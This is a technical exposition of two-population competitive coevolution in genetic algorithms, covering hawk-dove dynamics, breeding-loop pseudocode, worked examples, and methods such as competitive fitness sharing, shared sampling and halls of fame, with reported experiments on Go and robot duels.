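Suppose that A starts with 60 percent hawks and B with 40 percent. A's hawks score 0.2 more than its doves, and B's hawks score 0.2 less than its doves, so the share of hawks rises in A and falls in B. This widens both gaps, which speeds up the change at first. The shares of hawks in A and B are 74 and 26 percent after two units of time, 92 and 8 after four, and 99 and 1 after six. A ends up all hawks and B all doves. Starting from 51 and 49 percent gives the same result but takes longer.

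An excess of hawks in A hurts the hawks in B but not those in A, because A's hawks never meet one another. As B's hawks disappear, A's hawks do even better. In this game, a single population keeps a mixture of hawks and doves, but with separate populations, hawks take over A and doves take over B. A's agents then earn 2 per match and B's earn nothing.

If the two populations start with exactly equal shares of hawks, the equations keep them equal, and both move towards one-half just as a single population would. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) makes this point and notes that the balance is unstable. Whichever population has even slightly more hawks ends up with all of them, and in a real program chance makes the shares unequal.

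### Why two populations cannot settle on a mixture

The result does not depend on the numbers in the hawk-dove table. It helps to replace each share with the logarithm of the ratio of hawks to doves: u = ln(p/(1 − p)) for A and v = ln(q/(1 − q)) for B. The equations become:

du/dt = 1 − 2q

dv/dt = 1 − 2p

Since q depends only on v, and p only on u, neither u nor v affects its own speed. The motion can therefore stretch or bend a patch of starting points in the (u, v) plane, but it cannot change the patch's area. A mixture that attracted everything near it would shrink a patch to a point, so no such mixture can exist.

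Hofbauer gives the argument for any number of genotypes and compares the populations to particles moving in an incompressible fluid. According to *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012), Ritzberger and Weibull proved the property in 1995 for games with more than two sides. In a single population the argument fails, because a genotype's own share affects its growth. In hawk-dove the equation becomes du/dt = 1 − 2h, where u is now ln(h/(1 − h)), so u falls whenever hawks exceed half the population.

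A resting state attracts nearby states only if each population has a single genotype and each genotype is the only best reply to the other. A mixture can still be a resting state, but with two genotypes in each population it is either unstable, as in hawk-dove, or the centre of a set of closed loops. On these loops, the genotypes' shares circle the mixture indefinitely without getting closer to it, which is one source of the cycling that causes problems in many two-population runs.

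An older version of the theorem uses no equations of motion. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist any rare newcomer. *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (Selten, 1978) shows that when the two sides of a contest have different roles, such as owner and intruder, no strategy that randomises in either role can be evolutionarily stable.

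A short proof in lecture notes by Geritz (2011) shows why. If a strategy randomises as the intruder, some other way of playing the intruder must do equally well against the owners. A newcomer that plays this way as the intruder, and like everyone else as the owner, earns as much against the residents as they earn against each other. To keep it out, the residents would have to do better than the newcomer against other newcomers. They cannot, because an intruder faces only owners, and newcomers play exactly like residents when they are owners.

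### Where the theorem stops applying

The replicator equation is an idealisation, and some details of a real algorithm can change the result. Hofbauer discusses a variant by Maynard Smith that divides each growth rate by the population's average payoff. This variant does shrink areas, and it converges to the mixture in games where the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same total. Under other variants, populations move away from the mixture from almost every starting point. The hawk-dove result holds more generally. Hofbauer shows that an unstable balance of this kind normally stays unstable under any rule that makes genotypes with higher payoffs grow faster.

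Mutation also moves populations towards a mixture, but at ordinary rates its effect is too weak. If hawks turn into doves and doves into hawks at a rate of 0.01 per unit of time, the equations above settle at 99 percent hawks in one population and 1 percent in the other. The rate would have to exceed 0.25 to keep both populations at half hawks. A designer can instead make an agent's score depend again on how common its strategy is in its own population. Competitive fitness sharing does this by making a win worth less when many agents in the same population beat the same opponent.

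### Experiments with people

Oprea and colleagues tested the hawk-dove prediction on students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. The payoffs were 0 for a hawk against a hawk, 15 for a hawk against a dove, 3 for a dove against a hawk and 9 for a dove against a dove. With these payoffs, the predicted share of hawks in one population is two-thirds. Students could switch between the two options, which had neutral labels, at any moment during a two-minute period. Each student played everyone else in the session for ten periods and only the members of the other half for the other ten, without being told which arrangement was in force.

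In the one-population periods, the share of hawks reached two-thirds within seconds and stayed there. In the two-population periods, the halves gradually diverged, and by the end of a period one had about 60 percentage points more hawks than the other. The gap in the one-population periods was 23 points, close to the 21 that chance alone would produce. The separation was incomplete, as one or two of the six students in the dovish half still played hawk and about one in the hawkish half played dove. Earlier experiments had shown much weaker separation. In one by Friedman, with only 10 to 16 rounds, just 14 percent of two-population groups came within one player of the predicted split.

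The experiment supports the theory but doesn't test a program, because people choose between strategies for many reasons, while a genetic algorithm only copies high scorers. Some students in the dovish halves may have kept playing hawk to try to force the other side to back down, which could explain why those halves converged less completely. Oprea and colleagues also point out that those students had less to gain from switching to dove.

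A program can also mix the two designs by having agents play some matches within their own population. Let k be the fraction of matches against the other population. In the example with V = 2 and C = 4, the lead of A's hawks is then 1 − 2[(1 − k)p + kq]. With 60 percent hawks in A and 40 percent in B, the lead is 0.4k − 0.2, so the share of hawks in A falls back towards half if k is below one-half and grows if k is above it. *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games* (Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2016) proves that the switch happens at exactly one-half whenever C is twice V. For other values of V and C, there is a range of k above one-half in which one population becomes uniform while the other keeps a mixture.

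They tested this on 144 people, using the same payoffs as Oprea and colleagues, for which the intermediate range runs from one-half to two-thirds. When the fraction of outside matches was 0, 0.2 or 0.4, the gap in hawk play between the two groups was at most 13 percentage points in the last minute. The results varied most at 0.6, inside the intermediate range, where three sessions had gaps of 31, 37 and 65 points and the other three stayed near 15, close to what one population would produce. At 0.8, the gap was between 70 and 95 points in five of the six sessions and 45 in the other. When all matches were against the other group, the gap averaged 93 points.

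## Running a two-population algorithm, step by step

A two-population program is a pair of ordinary genetic algorithms that share a table of match results. The program reads the table by rows to score population A and by columns to score population B.

### The full loop

In the version below, every agent in A plays every agent in B, and the genotypes are bit strings. R[i][j] is 1 if agent i of A beats agent j of B, 0.5 if they draw and 0 if agent i loses.

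```
A = n random genotypes
B = m random genotypes, drawn independently

repeat for the chosen number of generations:
    for every i from 1 to n and every j from 1 to m:
        R[i][j] = result for A[i] of a match with B[j]

    for every i:  fitnessA[i] = average of R[i][j] over all j
    for every j:  fitnessB[j] = average of 1 - R[i][j] over all i

    newA = breed(A, fitnessA, settingsA)
    newB = breed(B, fitnessB, settingsB)
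    A = newA
    B = newB

breed(P, fitness, settings):
    Q = copies of the best few members of P
    until Q is as large as P:
        pick two parents from P, with odds proportional to fitness
        child = the two parents recombined
        flip each bit of child with probability settings.mutation
        add child to Q
    return Q
```

The program must score both populations before it replaces either. If it replaced A first and then scored B against the new A, B would be adapting to a later version of A. Some designers do this on purpose, as described below, but it is also easy to do by mistake. If every agent in a population scores zero, the odds for picking parents are undefined, and the program should pick parents at random.

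In a game with dice, each entry in the table should be the average result of several games. In a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, the program needs a second table for B's payoffs, because 1 − R[i][j] no longer gives them.

### One generation by hand

Suppose that each population has four agents, and that A2 is a copy of A1. The table shows the results for A:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | Wins for A's agent |
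|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wins for B's agent | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | |

Under fitness-proportional selection, the expected number of copies in the next generation is 1.5 each for A1 and A2 and 0.5 each for A3 and A4. For B1 to B4, the expected numbers are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5. B4 has the highest because it beats A4 as well as A1 and A2, which share the common genotype. Selection therefore spreads the common A genotype and the B genotype that beats it at the same time.

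The next table follows the expected shares over five generations, without mutation or recombination, for large populations that start in these proportions:

| Generation | Genotype of A1 and A2, share of A | A3, share of A | B4, share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 38% |
| 2 | 88% | 9% | 70% |
| 3 | 81% | 19% | 95% |
| 4 | 19% | 81% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 95% |

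The common genotype keeps growing for two generations while B4 spreads, and then collapses. A3 takes over instead, because it is the only agent in A that can beat B4.

Even this depends on A3 surviving the early generations. In a real population of four, each of the four draws for the next generation has a one-in-eight chance of picking A3, so A3 has a 59 percent chance of disappearing immediately. B4 would then beat every agent left in A.

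### Same role or different roles

In a symmetric game, both populations can breed complete players. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) describes a single population as typical for such games, with several populations used where the players have different moves and objectives. A designer who uses two populations for a symmetric game still has to decide who moves first. If population A's agents always start, A learns only to play first and B learns only to play second. If every pair plays twice and each agent starts once, both populations learn the whole game, but two populations of 50 agents then need 5,000 games per generation.

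The other arrangement gives the populations different jobs, with solvers in A and testers in B, as in Hillis's sorting networks. These jobs can differ greatly in difficulty. In *A Host-Parasite Genetic Algorithm for Asymmetric Tasks*, Olsson measured the difference with a program that spends as many generations on each job as that job needs. It evolves sorting networks until one passes every current test, and stores a copy of it. It then keeps the networks fixed and evolves the tests until every network, whether stored or in the current population, fails at least one. It stores a test that defeated the newest stored network and goes back to evolving networks. Stored networks and tests serve as opponents but do not breed.

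Each stored network must pass all the earlier stored tests and one that its predecessor failed. So if the program never discards a stored test and every search succeeds, it must eventually reach a perfect network.

Olsson ran the program on networks with six and seven inputs, with 30 agents in each evolving population. With six inputs, finding a test that defeated the current best network took fewer than four generations on average, and finding a network that passed the test took 218. With seven inputs, the averages were 10 and 535. Finding tests therefore took only 2 to 3 percent of all generations, so a loop that breeds new tests every generation does a lot of unnecessary breeding.

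Olsson's program found a perfect network after evaluating less than two-thirds as many agents as the simple loop did, but it needed more matches in total. A match in the simple loop scores both a network and a test, whereas a match in Olsson's program scores only the side that is currently evolving. His program therefore doesn't save computing time if matches take up most of that time.

A designer can also treat the two populations differently within the simple loop. Olsson points out in a later article, *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces*, that the populations interact only through scoring, so each can have its own kind of genotype, recombination and mutation methods, population size and selection rule. This is why the breed routine in the pseudocode takes separate settings for A and B.

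Using the same settings for both populations can be a poor choice when their genotypes are of different kinds. In *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, Yo and de Jong (2007) evolved programs to decide whether a string of six bits holds an odd number of 1s, and evolved the test strings with the same settings. An ordinary genetic algorithm that scored each program on all the strings did better than every coevolutionary version. Yo and de Jong suggest that the same mutation and recombination settings affect bit strings and tree-shaped programs differently. They add that earlier researchers had already tuned the settings for the ordinary algorithm. Coevolution also has little advantage on this task, since there are only 64 possible strings and an ordinary algorithm can use them all.

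### What testers earn fitness for

In the basic loop, testers earn fitness by beating solvers. A tester that beats every solver therefore gets the highest possible score, although it doesn't show which solvers are better. The alternative is to reward testers for telling solvers apart. A tester makes one distinction for each pair of solvers in which one does better against it than the other. If every match ends in a win or a loss, the number of distinctions is the tester's wins times its losses, so a tester that beats every solver or none makes no distinctions.

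Yo and de Jong compared several ways of scoring, two of which use distinctions. In the simpler one, they count each tester's distinctions, rescale the counts so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and compute

fitness = 0.3 × rescaled count + 0.7 × share of opponents beaten

In the weighted version, a distinction counts for less if other testers make it too. If three testers all rank A1 above A3, each gets a third of a point for it. Applied to the testers in the four-by-four example, the two methods give:

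| Tester | Opponents beaten | Distinctions | Weighted distinctions | Fitness, simple count | Fitness, weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 1.67 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| B3 | 2 | 4 | 1.67 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| B4 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 0.525 | 0.825 |

Under the simple count, B4, which counters the common genotype, drops from first place to third. The weighted count puts it back in first by a wide margin, because B4 is the only tester that ranks A3 above any other solver.

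Yo and de Jong tested the methods on a small version of the majority task, with strings of nine bits. There are only 512 such strings, so they could measure each rule's true quality. They ran each method ten times, evolving 100 rules against 64 strings for 200 generations. For the same number of matches, all the coevolutionary versions found better rules than an ordinary genetic algorithm that scored each rule on all 512 strings, especially early in the run. The version with weighted distinctions did best, improving as much per generation as the ordinary algorithm with an eighth of the matches. Its fitness values also correlated most closely with the rules' true quality.

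Yo and de Jong report tiny p-values for these differences, but they calculated them by comparing the methods' average curves generation by generation. Successive generations of the same ten runs are not independent, so the ranking is less certain than such small p-values would normally indicate. The odd-or-even task gives the ranking some support, since weighted distinctions again did best among the coevolutionary versions.

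A looser rule sets a minimum requirement for breeding instead of ranking testers. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) describes work by Brant and Stanley in which mazes evolved alongside agents that try to solve them. Any maze that at least one agent solves can reproduce, and so can any agent that solves at least one maze. This removes impossible mazes without favouring the hardest solvable ones. In the four-by-four example, all eight individuals would qualify to breed, so B4 would gain nothing from beating the common genotype.

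### Updating together or in turn

In the basic loop, both populations change at once, and each responds to the other's previous generation. Alternatively, one population can breed while the other stays fixed. If A breeds first in the four-by-four example, its common genotype rises to 75 percent, and B's agents then play this new population. B4 now beats 87.5 percent of its opponents, so its share of B rises from 25 to 58 percent in one generation, compared with 38 percent when both populations update together.

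The order in which the populations evolve can favour one side. O'Reilly and colleagues give pseudocode in which the attackers breed first in every generation and the defenders then respond. They note that the algorithm allows more evolution of attacks than of defences, which they say can happen in real computer networks. A designer could avoid this by alternating which side goes first.

Some researchers use longer turns. Raj, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-objective Coevolutionary Approach to Game Balance using Hypervolume Movement Metrics*, breed offense and defense strategies for a simulated contest to test whether its rules favour one side. An offense strategy is a list of seven numbers and a defense strategy is a list of fifteen. Each population has 50 strategies, and every offense strategy meets every defense strategy, which takes 2,500 simulations per generation. The offense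 breeds for five generations against a fixed defense, then the defense breeds for five against a fixed offense. A run of 200 generations has 20 of these cycles.

Each side has two objectives, to spend little compared with its opponent and to come out well in the damage done. Raj and colleagues therefore use NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. One strategy dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. NSGA-II gives the top rank to the strategies that no other dominates, sets them aside, and repeats this with the rest to assign each lower rank. Within a rank, it favours strategies whose results differ most from their neighbours'. Tournaments of three select the parents. Each pair recombines with a probability of 0.9, and the mutation probability is 0.3. The offspring join their parents' generation, and the best 50 of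 the combined group survive.

Raj and colleagues also test whether the contest is fair. They run each side with control over its opponent's choices to find the best results it could get, then measure how far short it falls against a real opponent. If both sides fall short by about the same amount, they call the game balanced.

Several features of this program limit takeover without help from the second population. The program deletes duplicates, so exact copies cannot accumulate. The spending objective also helps. All offense strategies face the same defenses, so their opponents' average spending is the same, and only a strategy's own cost affects its rank on this objective. The cheapest strategy therefore survives even if it does almost no damage, and selection keeps a range of strategies from cheap to effective. A companion report, *Towards Balanced Wargames* (Raj, McKendrick and colleagues,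 2026), describes a run that ended with 13 undominated offense strategies and 24 undominated defense strategies.

Before averaging a strategy's results, Raj and colleagues discard any result more than two standard deviations from that strategy's mean, to reduce the effect of noise. This is risky because the outliers may be the first signs of a new counter-strategy. Suppose the results were only wins and losses, and an offense strategy played 50 defenses. The filter would discard its losses if there were fewer than ten, so the strategy would seem unbeaten until a fifth of the defenses could beat it. The real simulation gives a range of results, so the effect would be less clear-cut.

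Raj and colleagues alternate updates between the two populations to put focused pressure on one side at a time and to keep both from drifting at once. None of their baselines updates both sides together, so their results do not show whether alternating helped.

Long turns can also eliminate rare genotypes that are needed later, as the four-by-four example shows. If B does not evolve for five generations, the common genotype in A grows from 50 to 99.6 percent, and A3 shrinks to 0.2 percent, or an average of 0.1 agents in a population of 50. By the time B4 can spread, A3, the only genotype that beats it, has probably died out. These figures are for fitness-proportional selection, which does not protect rare genotypes. The longer the turns, the more important it is to add a rule that does, such as the ones in NSGA-II.

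### Population sizes and mutation rates

The larger each population is, the more precisely the program can score the other. If every match ends in a win or a loss, a solver that plays four testers can have only five different scores, while one that plays 64 can have 65. However, the amount of computation grows with the product of the two population sizes.

*Analysis of a Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm And DefendIt* (Lehre, Hevia Fajardo and colleagues, 2023) tests the effect of population size fairly directly. In its game, an attacker and a defender compete for ten resources over 40 time steps. Each player decides in advance at which steps to try to seize each resource, so a genotype has 400 bits. A player earns a resource's value for each step it holds it, but loses points if its attempts cost more than its budget.

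*Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation* (Lehre, 2022) gives an algorithm that replaces the full table of results with small comparisons. The program picks two random pairs, each with one defender and one attacker. The first pair wins if each of its members does at least as well against its partner as the corresponding member of the second pair would. Otherwise the second pair wins. The program copies the winning defender into the next defender population and the winning attacker into the next attacker population, mutates both, and repeats this until the new populations are full. In the four-by-four example, the pair of A1 and B4 would lose to the pair of A3 and B2, because A3 does better against B4 than A1 does.

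Lehre and colleagues compared populations of 500 with an algorithm that keeps a single defender and a single attacker. The single pair did better for the first 20,000 games and worse after about 50,000. They also tried every population size from 1 to 100. Adding one agent significantly raised the payoffs in 72 percent of the comparisons for defenders and 77 percent for attackers, and adding two did so in 95 and 87 percent. These differences disappeared once the payoffs had settled, which took between five and eight million games on average.

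Mutation rates should also differ between the populations, at least when their genotypes differ in length. In the nine-bit majority task, a rule has 32 bits and a test has nine. Yo and de Jong used a mutation rate of 0.01 for both. If that is the chance of flipping each bit, mutation leaves 72 percent of rules and 91 percent of tests unchanged. Setting the average number of flips per genotype instead of the rate per bit avoids this mismatch.

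Lehre and colleagues varied the players' budgets and found that equal numbers of flips are not always right either. With small budgets on both sides, most agents stayed within budget only if mutation flipped no more than about 0.44 bits per genotype on average. A tenfold increase in the attacker's budget raised the attackers' limit to 0.73 and left the defenders' at 0.44. They suggest that a small budget allows only genotypes made almost entirely of 0s, and that frequent mutation keeps pushing agents over budget. Lehre also proved that above a critical mutation rate the algorithm takes impractically long on any problem.

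### Keeping the pools apart

Programming errors can mix two populations of the same kind of agent. A common one is restarting the random number generator with the same seed before creating each population, which makes A and B identical if their genotypes have the same length. Another is keeping past champions from both populations in one list and letting the breeding routine draw parents from it. Separate lists for A and B prevent this second error.

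A simple check is to count how many genotypes appear in both populations after each generation. The count should stay at zero unless the genotypes are very short or the two populations have independently evolved the same solution. If a genotype appears in both, the program can skip the match between the two copies, as long as fitness is an average and not a total, so that playing one fewer match doesn't put an agent at a disadvantage.

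Comparing genotypes misses agents that have different code but play the same way. To find these, a programmer can compare the agents' moves in a fixed set of positions. Comparing only match results is less reliable, because agents that play differently can have the same record. In the four-by-four example, B2 and B3 have identical results against all four opponents, though they may play quite differently.

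## Choosing opponents and dividing credit for wins

In the basic loop, every agent in A plays every agent in B, and each win earns one point. A designer can change both rules. Matches often take most of a run's computing time, so playing fewer of them leaves room for larger populations or more generations, but each score then depends more on which opponents an agent happened to meet. Counting all wins equally gives an agent as much credit for beating a weak opponent that many others also beat as for being the only one to beat a strong opponent.

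### How many matches to play

In 1994 Karl Sims, who worked at Thinking Machines as Hillis did, described several ways of pairing agents. The table gives the number of matches each one takes per generation, where N is the number of agents in each population:

| Pairing | One population | If N = 50 | Two populations | If N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays everyone | (N² − N)/2 | 1,225 | N² | 2,500 |
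| Each agent plays one random opponent | N/2 | 25 | N | 50 |
| Everyone plays the last champion | N − 1 | 49 | 2N − 1 | 99 |
| Knock-out tournament | N − 1 | 49 | does not fit | |

A knock-out tournament takes N − 1 matches because each match eliminates one player. Reynolds credits Peter Angeline's 1993 tic-tac-toe players, which competed this way, with inspiring his game of tag. The drawback is that the second-best player may be drawn against the best in the first round, lose, and finish level with the worst. With two populations, the format stops working after one round because two winners from the same population cannot play each other.

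Testing an agent against one random opponent takes the least computation but gives the noisiest score. Suppose one agent in A beats 60 percent of B and another beats 40 percent. If each plays one random opponent, the better agent scores higher only 36 percent of the time, they tie 48 percent of the time, and the worse agent scores higher 16 percent of the time. The better agent scores higher 76 percent of the time with ten random opponents each, and 97 percent of the time with 50. Most of the improvement comes from the first ten opponents, which is why many programs use about that many.

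### Playing the other side's champion

Testing every individual against the same opponent removes the luck of being assigned a strong or weak one, and it takes few matches. Sims used the best individual of the previous generation as the opponent for all. With two populations of N individuals each, everyone in A plays B's last champion and everyone in B plays A's. This takes 2N − 1 matches, because the match between the two champions counts for both populations.

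His agents were simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. The genotype described both the body and the network that drove its muscles, so the two evolved together. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube, and after eight simulated seconds the program measured how far each was from it. If d₁ and d₂ are the two distances, the first creature's score is

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂)

A creature one unit from the cube whose opponent was three units away scored 1.5, and the opponent scored 0.5. If both touched the cube, the one that surrounded it more scored higher. Each creature started behind a sloping plane, which kept tall creatures further back so they could not win simply by falling on the cube. A typical population had 300 creatures. The best fifth survived each generation and produced the rest of the next one, and higher scorers had more offspring.

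Sims tried several pairings with one species and with two. He had no overall measure of success, so he judged the results by eye. Playing the champion gave the most interesting results. Runs with one species and with two both produced intriguing strategies, but those with two tended to produce richer interactions. In the best of these, both species learned to reach the cube and then evolved counterstrategies to each other. Some creatures pushed the opponent away, some moved the cube and followed it, and others covered the cube. In other runs, one species never evolved an effective counterstrategy to the other.

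This is weak evidence for separate populations, because another observer might have found different runs interesting. A drawback of the pairing was that most creatures did the same thing whatever their opponent did, and only a few could follow the cube when it moved. Sims thought creatures might become more adaptable if they had to beat many species at once.

He also warned that a champion's strategy can change suddenly from one generation to the next. The four-by-four example from the last section shows how badly this can go. A1 and B4 each have three wins, so they are the champions:

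| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only A3 beats B4, and only B4 beats A1. Under fitness-proportional selection, the next generation of A consists entirely of copies of A3, and B consists entirely of copies of B4. A1, which beat three-quarters of its opponents, is gone. Because B4 loses to A3, every member of B now scores zero, and B has no variation left for selection to act on. Sims's rules were gentler, because a creature scored higher for a narrow loss than for a bad one, and a fifth of the population always survived.

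### Competitive fitness sharing

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew looked for ways to limit the number of matches without losing variety. Their 1997 article, *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, sets out three methods. They had already used two of them in 1995 to improve play in several games, including Go, as Rosin notes in his list of papers, *Publications*.

Competitive fitness sharing changes what a win is worth. Each opponent has one point to give, and all the agents that beat it split the point equally. An agent's fitness is therefore

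fᵢ = Σ 1/Lⱼ

The sum runs over every opponent j that agent i beat, and Lⱼ is the number of agents in i's own population that beat j. Three agents beat B1 in the example, so each gets a third of a point. Two agents beat B2, and the same two beat B3, so these wins are worth half a point each. Only A3 beats B4, and it keeps the whole point:

| Agent | Wins | Shared fitness | Share of offspring, plain count | Share of offspring, shared fitness |
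|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 4/3 | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| A2 | 3 | 4/3 | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| A3 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 25% |
| A4 | 1 | 1/3 | 12.5% | 8.3% |

A3's share of the offspring doubles. In a population of four, its chance of disappearing in the next generation falls from 59 to 32 percent. A4 has as many wins as A3, but its share falls because two other agents also beat B1.

In lecture slides on the method, Todd Hester gives the example of a new individual that beats a parasite no individual could beat before. The new individual gets the full point for that win, however poorly it does against other parasites.

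The same rule works for B. Only B4 beats A1 and A2, so it gets a full point for each, plus a third of a point for beating A4. Its share of the offspring rises from 37.5 to 58 percent. B4 gets both full points even though A1 and A2 are copies, because sharing reduces the value of a win only when other agents in the same population have it too. This helps to slow a takeover, since an agent that can beat a common genotype earns points from every copy.

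### What sharing does over several generations

The next table repeats the five-generation forecast from the last section, again for large populations without mutation or recombination, and adds a version in which both populations use shared fitness:

| Generation | A1 and A2's genotype, plain count | The same, shared fitness | A3, plain count | A3, shared fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
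| 1 | 75% | 67% | 13% | 25% |
| 2 | 88% | 41% | 9% | 58% |
| 3 | 81% | 28% | 19% | 72% |
| 4 | 19% | 59% | 81% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 72% | 99.7% | 28% |

Both genotypes survive under sharing, whereas one replaces the other under a plain count of wins. With sharing, A3 receives all the points available for beating B4's copies, no matter how few copies of A3 there are. As long as every opponent loses to someone, A3's share of the next generation equals B4's share of the current one, so A3 cannot die out in this forecast while B4 exists.

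Sharing therefore makes an agent's score depend again on how common its genotype is in its own population, because copies split their points. If B stayed at its starting mixture, A3 would settle at a quarter of A, whereas a plain count of wins would eliminate it. But in the forecast where both populations evolve, A3's share keeps swinging between about 28 and 72 percent.

A genotype benefits only if it beats an opponent that few others can beat. A4 beats no such opponent, so it shrinks to less than a tenth of a percent of the population by the fourth generation. Likewise, a genotype that beats everything its rivals beat, and more, will still take over.

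A more practical problem is that agents can earn credit by luck. Suppose that a strong backgammon player wins 98 percent of its games against anyone in a population of 50. If each of the 50 plays it once per generation, at least one will beat it in 64 percent of generations, and the winners will split a whole point. Playing several games per pairing and giving credit only for winning a majority of them removes most of these false rewards, but takes more computation.

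### Shared sampling

Fitness sharing determines how matches are scored, but not how many are played. Shared sampling picks a small group of opponents that together pose as many different challenges as possible. *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network* (Lubberts and Miikkulainen, 2001) describes a procedure that starts with the individual that beat the most opponents in the previous generation. It then adds one that did well against the opponents the first did badly against, and continues until the sample is large enough.

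Suppose the program must pick two agents from A to test the next generation of B. It picks A1, which beat B1, B2 and B3. A3 is the obvious partner because it is the only agent that beat B4, so together they beat everyone in B. Choosing by number of wins would have given A1 and A2, which are copies of each other.

A common version of the program gives each candidate 1/(1 + b) points for every opponent it beat, where b is the number of agents already in the sample that beat the same opponent. Once A1 is in the sample, its copy A2 earns half a point for each of its three wins, for a total of 1.5, while A3 earns 1. The program therefore picks A2 next, and A3 enters the sample only if it has a third place. Removing duplicates before sampling avoids this.

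In the full table, every match scores two agents. When the 50 agents in A play a sample of ten opponents from B, the results can score A but do little to rank those ten within B, because the other 40 have not played. B therefore needs its own matches against a sample from A. Two populations of 50 with samples of ten need 1,000 matches per generation, compared with 2,500 for the full table. With 500 agents in each population, the figures are 10,000 and 250,000.

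### The hall of fame

Shared sampling draws opponents only from the previous generation, so a population can lose the ability to beat opponents that have died out. The hall of fame stores the best individual from each generation, and later agents play some of these past champions as well as current opponents. Lubberts and Miikkulainen store the individual with the most wins, not the one with the highest shared fitness. They report that Rosin found choosing from the hall of fame at random worked just as well as shared sampling.

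Casas relays an objection from Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who evolved robots to chase and flee from each other. As the hall of fame grows, agents are selected less for beating current opponents and more for beating old ones. If 50 agents in A each play 50 current opponents and every stored champion, matches against the champions make up a third of the total after 25 generations and four-fifths after 200. Over those 200 generations, the agents in A would play almost a million matches against stored champions.

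Drawing a fixed number of champions keeps the amount of computation and the balance between past and current opponents constant, but each champion appears less often as the hall of fame grows. If a program draws eight champions from a hall of 500, each champion in the hall has a 1.6 percent chance of selection. The average opponent from the hall is 250 generations old and may be too weak to reveal differences between current agents.

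### Tests on Nim, tic-tac-toe and Go

Rosin and Belew tested their methods on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. Hester notes that they stopped a run when it reached perfect play. This makes the methods easy to compare by how long each takes to get there. It also limits the experiments to games where the algorithm can reach perfect play.

Lubberts and Miikkulainen used all three methods together on a harder game, breeding neural networks to play Go on a small board. One population was selected for playing well in general and the other for exploiting the first one's weaknesses. Each run had 250 generations. To keep either population from winning every game, the program gave the weaker one extra points at the start of the game, adding one at a time.

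For comparison, some networks evolved against a fixed opponent, the free program GNU Go. They needed 18 generations to beat it and then almost stopped improving, because their fitness measured only how well they played against GNU Go. In a typical coevolutionary run, networks beat GNU Go after five generations. By the seventh, they could beat all 40 of the networks that had trained against GNU Go, and they kept improving.

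Then they switched off one method at a time and counted the generations until the networks first beat GNU Go:

| Method switched off | Average generations to beat GNU Go |
|---|---|
| Competitive fitness sharing | 29 |
| Shared sampling | 20 |
| Hall of fame | 12 |
| None | 7 |

Each method helped, and fitness sharing helped most. But the test favours methods that work early. A hall of fame helps little in the first dozen generations, when there are few past champions to store and the populations have had little time to lose the ability to beat them. GNU Go was also easy to beat on so small a board, and people could still beat the networks fairly easily. Lubberts and Miikkulainen do not say how many runs each average covers, so the gap between 12 and 7 may be partly due to chance.

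### Species champions in the robot duel

Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, got a varied set of opponents without shared sampling because their algorithm already sorted each population into species. Their neural networks controlled simulated robots. Two robots moved around a room, spending energy on movement and gaining it from food. If they collided, the one with more energy won.

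The algorithm, called NEAT, starts with simple networks and adds nodes and connections through mutation. It measures the distance between two networks by the genes that only one of them has and the difference in connection weights in the genes they share. Networks closer than a set threshold belong to the same species. Each network's fitness is its number of wins divided by the size of its species.

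This spreads credit differently from competitive fitness sharing. In the four-by-four example, A1 and A2 are one species and would get 1.5 points each. If A3 and A4 are different enough to be species of their own, they keep their single points:

| Rule | A1 and A2 together | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count of wins | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Competitive fitness sharing | 66.7% | 25% | 8.3% |
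| Sharing within species | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Sharing within species protects A4 only because its genotype is unusual, even though A1 can beat every opponent that A4 beats. Stanley and Miikkulainen wanted this protection because a newly added node usually makes a network worse until evolution has adjusted its weights, and a rule that rewarded only wins would remove the new design before then. The drawback is that the population also keeps agents that are different but not useful.

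The two separate populations took turns being evaluated. Each network played 12 opponents from the other population. Four were the champions of that population's four best species, so they were both strong and genetically different. The other eight were chosen at random from a hall of fame that held the champion of every generation. The robots played each pairing twice, once from each starting position, for 24 games in total. A win earned one point, and a loss or a game without a winner after 750 time steps earned nothing.

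So two-thirds of the games were against past champions, however long the run lasted. The saving in time was essential because each run of 500 generations took five to ten days on a computer of the time. The algorithm's own bookkeeping took less than 1 percent of that. Stanley and Miikkulainen rejected methods that need a full table of results as too slow.

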